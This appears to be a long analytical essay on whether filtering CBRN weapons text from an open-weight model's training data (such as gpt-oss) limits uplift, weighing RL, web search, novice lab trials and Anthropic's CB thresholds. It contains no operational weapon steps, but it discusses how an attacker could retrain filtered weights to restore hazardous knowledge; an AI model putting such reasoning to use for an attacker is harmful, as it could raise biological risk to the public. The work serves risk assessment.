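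Suppose a filtered model answers 40 of 100 factual questions before RL and 52 afterwards. The score alone doesn't show whether it learned 12 new facts or got better at recalling facts it had already stored from passing mentions that the filter missed. To find out, a researcher could check before RL which facts the model can complete when given the original passage, as Calderon and colleagues did, or use invented facts that it can't have read anywhere.

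The two explanations have different consequences for a developer. If RL only improves recall, an attacker who runs it can recover only the knowledge the filter left in, and a more thorough filter would give better protection. RL would also help the unfiltered model, perhaps more than the filtered one, because the unfiltered model has more stored facts to recall.

### How new knowledge enters during RL

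The limits above apply to a model that practises on its own and gets only a right-or-wrong score. Developers usually give models more information than that, and models can learn new facts in at least four ways.

| Source of new facts | What it can supply | Use in the biology training of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | Facts in the questions, the options and the expected answers | Public, internal and synthetic task sets |
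| Detailed graders | Which parts of an answer are wrong, and perhaps why | Not described |
| Tools | Whatever the model finds when it uses them | A web browser |
| Real experiments | Facts that nobody has written down | None mentioned |

Some practice tasks contain a good deal of information, but the model doesn't learn from them the way it learns from pretraining text. RL usually trains a model only on the words it writes itself, so it doesn't learn to predict the question. A fact from the question reaches the weights mainly when the model repeats or uses it in an attempt that earns a reward. The expected answers affect the weights through the rewards, each of which carries at most one bit of information.

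The synthetic tasks may also have passed some of o3's knowledge to gpt-oss. To plant realistic errors in the protocols, o3 had to use its knowledge of how such work goes wrong, and gpt-oss learned a little of this each time it was rewarded for finding an error. It learned much less than it would have from distillation, because it was given only the altered protocols and not o3's reasoning. It is unclear whether o3 had the same CBRN filter. If it did not, some knowledge from filtered documents could have reached gpt-oss indirectly, though protocols for ordinary laboratory work seem unlikely to contain it.

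A detailed grader can give the model more than one bit of information per answer. If a grader marks an essay about glazes on 20 separate points and the model learns its result on each, it could receive up to 20 bits. If it receives only the total, there are 21 possible scores and the limit is about 4.4 bits. In the word-problem experiments, rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised accuracy on the harder problems by 4–5%. Written criticism can provide even more information, because it can include the correct fact when an answer gets one wrong. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that adding written critiques of earlier failures cut the number of training steps by more than half. However, the grader has to know the subject. A model that grades answers about a filtered subject can only provide information from text it was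 trained on or given.

Tools give a model the most access to new knowledge during reinforcement learning. Besides the biology tasks, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the browsing tasks it had used for Deep Research, its product for long web searches. Every page the model opened put new text in its context. If it summarised a page correctly and then earned a reward, training would have made the model more likely to produce that summary, including any facts in it. In the cybersecurity half of the study, OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions to the practice challenges so that the model could not look them up.

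Real experiments could teach a model things that no document contains. A potter who fires a test tile finds out whether the glaze cracks, and a model that received the results of thousands of firings could learn how a particular clay behaves. This would bypass both the filter and the limits of the published literature. But RL needs many attempts, and firing a kiln takes a day, while running a program takes a second. Wallace and colleagues mention no laboratory feedback in their biology training. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the model ran commands in a real terminal and saw what they did, so it got experimental feedback that was fast and easy to obtain.

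### What "beyond RL" means for gpt-oss

OpenAI remarked that the filtered documents might bring gains "over incremental RL". That RL included biology texts, answer keys, a web browser and tasks built with specialists, so the model could have gained some new knowledge along with any new skill. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning.

The difference defined at the start, S(1, 1, T) − S(0, 1, T), therefore depends on what training R = 1 refers to. If it refers to RL on mathematics with a right-or-wrong grader, the filtered model learns almost no specialised facts, and restoring the documents would still add nearly all of them. If it refers to the stage that OpenAI ran, the model may already have learned some of what the documents contain. Restoring them would then add less, and a reader might wrongly conclude that better reasoning had made up for the missing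 knowledge.

The question sets alone can't have supplied much of the missing knowledge. The released version of WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions (the first preprint had 4,157), so a complete answer key holds at most about 7,300 bits, roughly as much as four pages of text at 3 bits per token. The questions themselves contain more information, but at 100 tokens each they would total about 370,000 tokens, compared with the 305 million on which O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models. OpenAI used only the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. It also used other task sets, though Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small.

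Web browsing during training is harder to rule out as a source of missing knowledge. As an illustration, a model that made 50,000 attempts and read 10,000 tokens of web pages in each would read 500 million tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used. But if training covers only the model's own words, most of that text would not directly change the weights, and the model would retain mainly what it wrote down in successful attempts. It would learn search skills most thoroughly, since they help with every question.

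The fully tuned gpt-oss had a browser on OpenAI's four internal tests, so its scores reflect both facts it learned during RL and facts it looked up while answering. Testing the same model without a browser, before and after the extra biology training, would have shown how much knowledge the training added to its weights.

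## Whether search can replace stored knowledge

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a search tool, so the filtered documents matter to the worst case only if they contain something that search can't supply. In the earlier notation, their contribution is S(1, 1, 1) − S(0, 1, 1), the gap between an unfiltered and a filtered model when both have had the same RL and can use search.

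### What a model needs before a search helps

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple model that uses search. The model reasons in writing until it needs more information, then writes a query between two markers. A program detects the markers, runs the query and pastes the top passages into the model's context. The model then either searches again or answers. Commercial research agents do this over many more rounds. According to *SearchArt* (2026), they also revise their assumptions as they read, look for gaps in their findings and combine the results into a report.

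Suppose someone asks such a model why a church clock gains ten seconds a day in winter. The cause is that the pendulum's steel rod shrinks in the cold. A drop of 20°C shortens it by about 0.024%, and because a shorter pendulum swings faster, the clock runs about 0.012% fast. A model that has learned this physics will look up how much steel shrinks in the cold. A model that hasn't may search for clocks that run fast in winter and get pages about daylight saving time. It may also accept a forum post that attributes the gain to the weight of ice on the pendulum, unless it has learned that weight hardly affects the rate. It also has to combine a clockmaker's record of the rod, a table of how much metals expand and some local temperatures, because no single page has all three.

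Stored knowledge helps at each of these points. A CBRN filter leaves most general science in place, so a filtered model would be more like one that knows physics but has never read about tower clocks. It could probably search fairly well. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did nearly as well as unfiltered ones when given the right passage, but they didn't have to find it themselves.

### What trained search models show

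Jin and colleagues used RL to train Qwen models of two sizes to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, rewarding only a correct final answer. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method, which also gives the model no example reasoning to imitate. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers in Jin's study across seven sets of factual questions.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
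|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| RL without search | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Retrieved passages, no RL | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| RL with search | 30.3 | 43.1 |

The smaller model with search beat the larger one that had RL but no search, so search more than made up for the difference in size on these questions. But the larger model benefited more from search. Its lead grew from 4.7 points without search to 12.8 with it, or to 6.0 when training began from the instruction-tuned versions of both models. If search simply filled gaps in knowledge, the lead should have shrunk. Larger models both know more and reason better, so it is unclear which advantage helped.

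In Jin and colleagues' study, RL mostly taught the models how to search. They excluded the retrieved passages from training, and the larger model's average fell from 43.1% to 34.3% when they included the passages.

Some newer agents do well with search despite knowing relatively little. The agent in *REDSearcher* (2026) scored lowest of the systems compared when none had tools, but scored well with them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a similar case on BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts that usually take a long web search to answer. Without tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5%. With search, they reached 69.8% and 73.0%, so the gap shrank from 24 points to three.

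DeepSeek's model may simply be better at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* separates searching from remembering by using 335 new human-written questions, each of which depended on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them from memory. With search, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 38.3% and MiniMax M2.5 28.0%, which suggests that better searching explains part of how DeepSeek caught up.

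These questions are a useful parallel to filtering, because the models had plenty of background knowledge but lacked a key fact. With search, the 11 models tested averaged 64% on BrowseComp and 36% on the new questions. Individual scores fell by 14 to 36 points, though the abstract gives a range of 25 to 40. Trained people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. Stored knowledge may therefore have added nearly 30 points to the scores of models that could already search. Some of that gain could be leakage, since BrowseComp had been public for about a year and models may have seen its answers in training.

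The models' search records help explain the drop. In more than half of all queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. The models often guessed an answer and used search to check it. Even when a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed collection, leaving only documents that were irrelevant or merely looked relevant. Six models answered an average of 6.2% of questions correctly when they could search this collection and 26.1% without a search tool. The collection was unusually misleading, but the result shows that search can make a model abandon a correct answer it already had. It also shows how easily researchers can underestimate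 stored knowledge. *DeepStress* (2026) uses the same question set and assumes its documents are too recent for current models to know, yet these models answered about a quarter of the questions from memory.

### Biology tests with and without a browser

Developers rarely publish biology scores for the same model with and without search. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is the most useful exception. The deep research model is an early version of o3 that OpenAI trained with RL to browse the web and write long reports. Browsing added four points on the Tacit Knowledge test, three on the biology part of WMDP and one on ProtocolQA. On BioLP-Bench, which like ProtocolQA tests finding faults in laboratory protocols, the scores with and without browsing differed by two points. OpenAI also credits browsing with improving the model's score on a virology test, but gives no score without it.

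OpenAI says its safeguards for o-series models include removing text that could help with CBRN weapons, so the deep research model was probably filtered. This also makes it more likely that o4-mini, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, was filtered. If the filter had removed facts that these tests require, and those facts were easy to find online, browsing should have raised the scores a lot. The small gains suggest that the tests don't depend much on the missing documents, or that the model failed to find or use equivalent material. WMDP also had little room for improvement, since the model already scored 87% without browsing.

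Searching may have raised the ProtocolQA score, since the original protocols are published and a model could in principle find one and spot the planted error. But the one-point gain is only about one question out of 108.

Search raised gpt-oss's score on Tacit Knowledge by 8.4 points, more than it raised deep research's. That fits with search helping more when a model has less stored knowledge, but it is only one comparison between two models that differ in many ways.

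Browsing makes a much larger difference when a page states the answer outright. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, deep research scored 86%, compared with 55% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. The two models differ in more than browsing, so browsing may not account for the whole gap.

A model can also score higher with a browser because it finds the test's answers online. In OpenAI's college-level hacking exercises, deep research succeeded in 56.8% of attempts with a browser. When OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the figure fell to 39%, which was not clearly different from its success rate without a browser. The four-point gain on Tacit Knowledge can't have come from finding answers online, because OpenAI never published those questions.

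The 2026 evidence is less helpful. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.7% on Tacit Knowledge, just above the experts' consensus score of 80%, but does not discuss how much browsing contributes to the biology scores. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that model scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio's summary does not separate what the model remembered from what it may have looked up.

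Training on the subject may still matter, though the evidence is weak. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model from June 2026, did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on evaluations of virology and biological threats. OpenAI had expected this because it had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on those subjects.

### Where search should fail

Restoring the filtered documents would often not help with material that isn't online, because such material is often unpublished. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on unpublished laboratory results about which proteins bind to each other, and gave the model a computer and a browser. It found the right protein at least once in four attempts in only 0.4% of cases. Restoring published documents would not have supplied those results. Stored knowledge has an advantage over search only for text that a developer collected but a search tool can't reach, such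 as pages that have since disappeared or books that no search engine covers.

Practical know-how that nobody wrote down is also missing from both. SecureBio's virology test covers visual and tacit knowledge, and text is a poor source of either. However, people sometimes reveal part of their know-how, for example in passing remarks about what went wrong. A model trained on thousands of such remarks might learn a pattern that none of them states, as the models in *Connecting the Dots* did with distances between cities. A search tool returns individual pages, so the model would have to suspect the pattern before it could look for the pages that reveal it.

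An offline user with no stored documents to search has only the model's weights, so restoring the filtered documents to training would add everything in them that RL had not supplied. Search can work offline, though. Jin and colleagues' models searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, and someone with a collection of specialised papers could let a model search them in the same way. For that person, retraining the model on the papers is worthwhile only if the model uses them better from memory than by looking them up.

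#### Questions that need many sources

Stored knowledge should help most when a question depends on many scattered facts. Suppose a search finds each required fact 95% of the time, and a model trained on the documents independently remembers each one 60% of the time. If that model can also search, it lacks a given fact 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of the time. The table shows the chance of having every fact.

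| Facts needed | Search only | Search and stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% |

The documents add three points when a question needs one fact and 32 points when it needs 40 facts. On a test of single-fact questions, search could therefore appear to replace the documents even if a large gap remained on longer tasks. The real advantage of the documents is probably smaller than in the table, because facts repeated on many pages are easy to find and easy to remember, and because an agent can search again when it notices something is missing.

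Context size also limits search. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* had a context of 256,000 tokens, enough for about 25 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each. An agent that needs hundreds of papers has to summarise them as it goes, and may drop a detail that later turns out to matter. Training has no such limit on the number of papers, although models often fail to recall or combine what they have stored.

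No published study seems to have tested questions that need hundreds of sources at once, but agents already have trouble with fewer. *DeepStress* notes that even the best retrieval systems miss many of the relevant documents when a question requires combining evidence from many pages. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that on open-ended research questions, its model tended to rely on stored knowledge when it should have searched more widely. A filtered model with the same habit would do worse because its stored knowledge would have gaps. More RL on long searches could correct the habit.

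### Whether a person could do the searching

O'Brien and colleagues object that a person could use the same search tool without the model, and this objection holds even if search restores a filtered model's score. The model would add little for facts that are easy to find, and it may not find facts that are hard to find.

The reply is that a model helps by finding and assembling the sources. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument in its privacy rules. A person's address, interests and family ties may each be harmless on a public page, but OpenAI warns that deep research could make them easier to assemble and that someone could misuse the result. It therefore trained the model to refuse such requests, although a determined person could collect the same facts by hand. Biology experts who tested deep research also thought it was better than o1 at connecting scattered knowledge, though they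 didn't measure how much of the improvement came from browsing.

*LiveBrowseComp* reports human scores that allow a rough check on whether search can replace stored knowledge. On BrowseComp, where the models could draw on memory, they averaged about 34 points more than people with web search. Their lead fell to about five points on the new questions, where memory was little use. This favours O'Brien and colleagues, because most of the models' advantage over human searchers seems to have come from what they already knew. Restoring the documents could therefore increase uplift.

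But the people in that study were trained for the task and spent at least two hours on a question before giving up. A novice who doesn't know a field's vocabulary would probably search much less well. Even an agent that searches no better than a person saves its user a lot of reading. O'Brien and colleagues' argument is stronger for a single fact that anyone could look up than for a long project in which a beginner doesn't know what to look for.

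A company that hosts a model can limit what its search tool does. For deep research, OpenAI uses a blocklist, filters the model's output and monitors accounts for abuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High capability in biology and describes safeguards adapted to each. Such a company could filter a subject out of the training text and also block searches about it, so that each measure covers a weakness of the other. The developer of an open-weight model can't block searches, because the attacker chooses the search tool. A search company might notice suspicious queries, but the developer can't rely on that, and searching a private collection of papers doesn't involve a search company.

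## Whether higher scores mean more help for an attacker

Suppose restoring the filtered documents raised a model's score on a proxy benchmark by ten points, even after the same RL and with a search tool. This would help an attacker only if the extra correct answers concerned a step where people would otherwise fail, the user could act on them, and nothing else stopped the project.

The effect of a ten-point gain depends on which step it improves. Suppose a beginner building a wooden canoe has a 90% chance of choosing suitable wood, a 50% chance of bending the ribs without cracking them, and a 10% chance of making the hull watertight. If these chances are independent, she has a 4.5% chance of building a usable canoe. The table shows how that overall chance changes when a model improves one of the three by ten points.

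| Step that improves | Chance of a usable canoe | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wood (90% to 100%) | 5.0% | 1.1 times |
| Bending the ribs (50% to 60%) | 5.4% | 1.2 times |
| Sealing the hull (10% to 20%) | 9.0% | 2 times |

A benchmark with equal numbers of questions on wood, ribs and hulls would show the same gain in all three cases. The gain also doesn't help her if she has no workshop, or if she can't tell a sound seam from a leaky one and so can't use good advice about sealing seams.

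### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of uplift, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone.

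The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They included o3, the model OpenAI compared gpt-oss against, so the trial is a fairly good match for gpt-oss in timing and model ability.

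The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. Two more completions in the group with models would have given it the higher success rate.

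Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out that the models helped. It does show that the models did not make most novices competent within eight weeks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

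In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had got that far. A modest benefit seems most likely, but there may be no benefit.

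A trial of this size could hardly detect the effect of restored documents. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with a filtered model and 7.5% succeed with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, almost twenty times as many as in this trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

#### Where the novices got stuck

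The results for growing cells suggest that hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. If it were, the tasks that demand the most of it should have stopped the most people. Growing cells was expected to be one of those tasks, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but 55.3% of the participants without models managed it, far more than the researchers had anticipated. With models, 68.8% did. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

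Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, an American think-tank, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that wrong advice was frequent and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier.

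This weakens the view that nothing in a model's training would matter much, since better advice might have helped more people succeed. But the advice that failed concerned ordinary molecular biology, which a CBRN filter is unlikely to remove. Some of the errors also came from analysing sequences badly, which is closer to a failure of reasoning than a lack of documents. Restoring weapons documents to these models would probably have changed the trial's results very little.

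### The same generation of models on paper

Before the trial began, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026). Novices also do much better with models on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, while others could use only the internet.

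Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase, after adjusting for differences between participants and questions. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), not accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%.

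The contrast with the laboratory results is partly statistical, because Zhang and colleagues could average over many answers, whereas Hong and colleagues had nine completions in total. But the two kinds of task also differ in ways that affect how to interpret a benchmark score.

The experts who write benchmark questions have already picked out the relevant details, but a novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge the reply. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants often lacked the background to do this. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often have been the easiest way to show a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because watching someone do a procedure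 teaches things that are hard to put into text.

Mistakes are also a bigger setback in the lab than on a benchmark. Someone who answers a question wrong loses one mark and moves on, but a wrong choice of material can waste days and block every step that depends on it.

Even on a written test of common laboratory methods, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the models alone scored 49.2%. If users achieve only half of a model's score, a ten-point gain from restored documents might raise their scores by only five points. This gap may shrink as people get used to working with models, or as agents need less guidance.

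One task in the study bears more directly on documents. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and the benefit of having a model disappeared. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. The likely explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also propose, is that a model would have helped mainly by finding the right source. The comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. Still, it suggests that a model that has learned the right document's contents adds little for someone who already has the document and can follow it.

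### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

Developers can't wait for trials with thousands of participants, so they decide on less evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capability if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind.

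Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, came close to the higher threshold, CB-2. The public version, Fable 5, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards. In the system card for both, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic still places the model below CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

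The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical plant disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Outside graders estimated that plans of this quality would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams took 16 hours.

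Anthropic says the result suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. But with only six teams, chance alone would put two non-specialist teams at the top one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

No team worked without the model, either, so the time saved rests on the graders' estimate.

Anthropic's uplift trials were also small. In chemistry, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports that those with the model did significantly better, but one unusually weak or strong chemist among the three could have changed the comparison a lot. In biology, five teams of three people used the model to draw up plans, and Anthropic describes no comparison group. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also had specialists question the model, and several said it provided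 work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant.

The evidence against CB-2 mostly concerned judgement. The model recombined published knowledge well but seldom produced an idea that reviewers considered new. It sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and it overlooked how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before release, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

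The findings for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, follow the same pattern. In a summary dated October 2, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capability because it is about as capable as earlier models the company had put in that category as a precaution. This is weaker evidence than showing that novices can make weapons with it, and Anthropic had written of Mythos 5 that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. The company places Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model struggled to generate new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on papers' abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice.

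These decisions depend heavily on the opinions of a few dozen specialists. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the CB-2 finding for a later model, Mythos 5.1, also notes the reliance on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Anthropic holds that finding "with some uncertainty". The specialists may well be right, and a company that waited for statistical proof could release something dangerous in the meantime. But their opinions can't show what CBRN documents contribute. Anthropic says it filtered the training data of these models but doesn't say whether it removed CBRN text, and it reports no comparison with a version trained differently.

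The laboratory trial is consistent with Anthropic's more worried conclusions. Hong and colleagues tested beginners using models from 2025, while Anthropic's concern about novel weapons involves trained teams using a much stronger model. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and cite the gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues as an example of one.

### Who would gain from the documents

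No published trial has compared people using a filtered model with people using an unfiltered version of it, so any answer about who would benefit is an inference. The simplest argument is that the filtered documents should help novices most, because novices lack the basic material. Experts have already read much of it, so they should gain more from a model that reasons well than from the documents.

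Novices are the least able to use what the documents add. Suppose a project needs five right answers from a model, and restoring the documents raises the chance that each answer is right from 55% to 65%. A novice accepts the model's first answer, while an expert recognises a wrong answer and can ask up to three times for each one.

| User | Chance of five right answers, filtered model | Chance of five right answers, documents restored |
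|---|---|---|
| Novice, who can't spot errors | 5% | 12% |
| Expert, who can | 62% | 80% |

The novice's chance more than doubles but stays low, while the expert's rises by 18 percentage points, so the novice gains more by ratio and the expert gains more in points. The table also assumes that attempts are independent. A model that lacks a fact will often repeat the same mistake, so the expert would do worse with the filtered model than the table shows, unless the expert already knows the fact or can find it elsewhere.

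Anthropic's chemistry evaluations give some support to the idea that people need expertise to benefit. Users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5, although people without relevant expertise also did better than those who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but all of their participants were near-beginners and their sample was large enough to detect only a large difference.

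The crop exercise suggests that the group to worry about may be people whose expertise falls between a novice's and a specialist's. A biologist from another field can follow a technical answer and catch many of its errors but does not know the specialist literature. If a model can supply that knowledge, removing the literature from its training should hinder this biologist more than a novice, who can't use the answers, or a specialist, who doesn't need them. Restored CBRN documents would then be most valuable to trained scientists outside the relevant specialty, who far outnumber specialists.

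The documents probably also matter more for known weapons than for novel ones, because they describe what people have already done, which is the concern of CB-1. Poor ideas and poor judgement kept Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 below CB-2. Further RL might fix these weaknesses, but more text about existing weapons would not obviously do so. The documents could still help somewhat, since a model that had learned whole papers during training might rely less on their abstracts.

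Whoever restores the documents may gain little, since a capable biologist who has collected them could read them instead. People who later download the retrained weights may gain the most.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is how much danger a release adds, given the models, books and search engines that attackers can already use. Absolute risk is the total danger. A release can have a low marginal risk because it is harmless or because something equally dangerous is already available.

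A large gain in uplift need not mean an equally large gain in absolute risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports what forecasters would conclude if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated such a result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One way to get from five to two is to assume that people like the trial's participants account for a share s of the present risk and that everything else stays the same. Then

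(1 − s) + 5s = 2,

which gives s = 25%. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, but the sum shows why multiplying one route's success rate by five does not multiply the whole risk by five.

Absolute risk also depends on how many people try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the people who want to carry out such an attack seldom have the expertise and resources for it. If each person who tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, doubling that chance raises the expected number of successes from 0.01 to 0.02 when ten people try, and from one to two when 1,000 people try. More people could also try if a model seems to make success achievable, and a trial with recruited volunteers can't measure that effect.

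OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was partly about marginal risk, since it compared the model with open-weight models that anyone could already download. That is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if its equal is freely available. But the standard becomes weaker when every developer applies it in turn. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 5% over what it was just before. After 15 releases the chance has risen by a factor of

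1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1.

Each of the 15 developers could correctly report that its own model added only a little, yet the total would still have doubled. Because nobody can recall published weights, the starting point for the next comparison never falls. Measurement error also makes a 5% increase far too small for a benchmark or a laboratory trial to detect, so each developer might even sincerely report no increase.

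Restored documents could enter such a sequence without any developer deciding to include them. If someone retrained gpt-oss on CBRN text and published the result, attackers would already have that version when the next company assessed its own model. That company could then leave its training text unfiltered, compare its model with the retrained gpt-oss, and find almost no marginal risk. Comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals, would show the accumulated increase. But whoever released last would then have to answer for an increase that came mostly from others.
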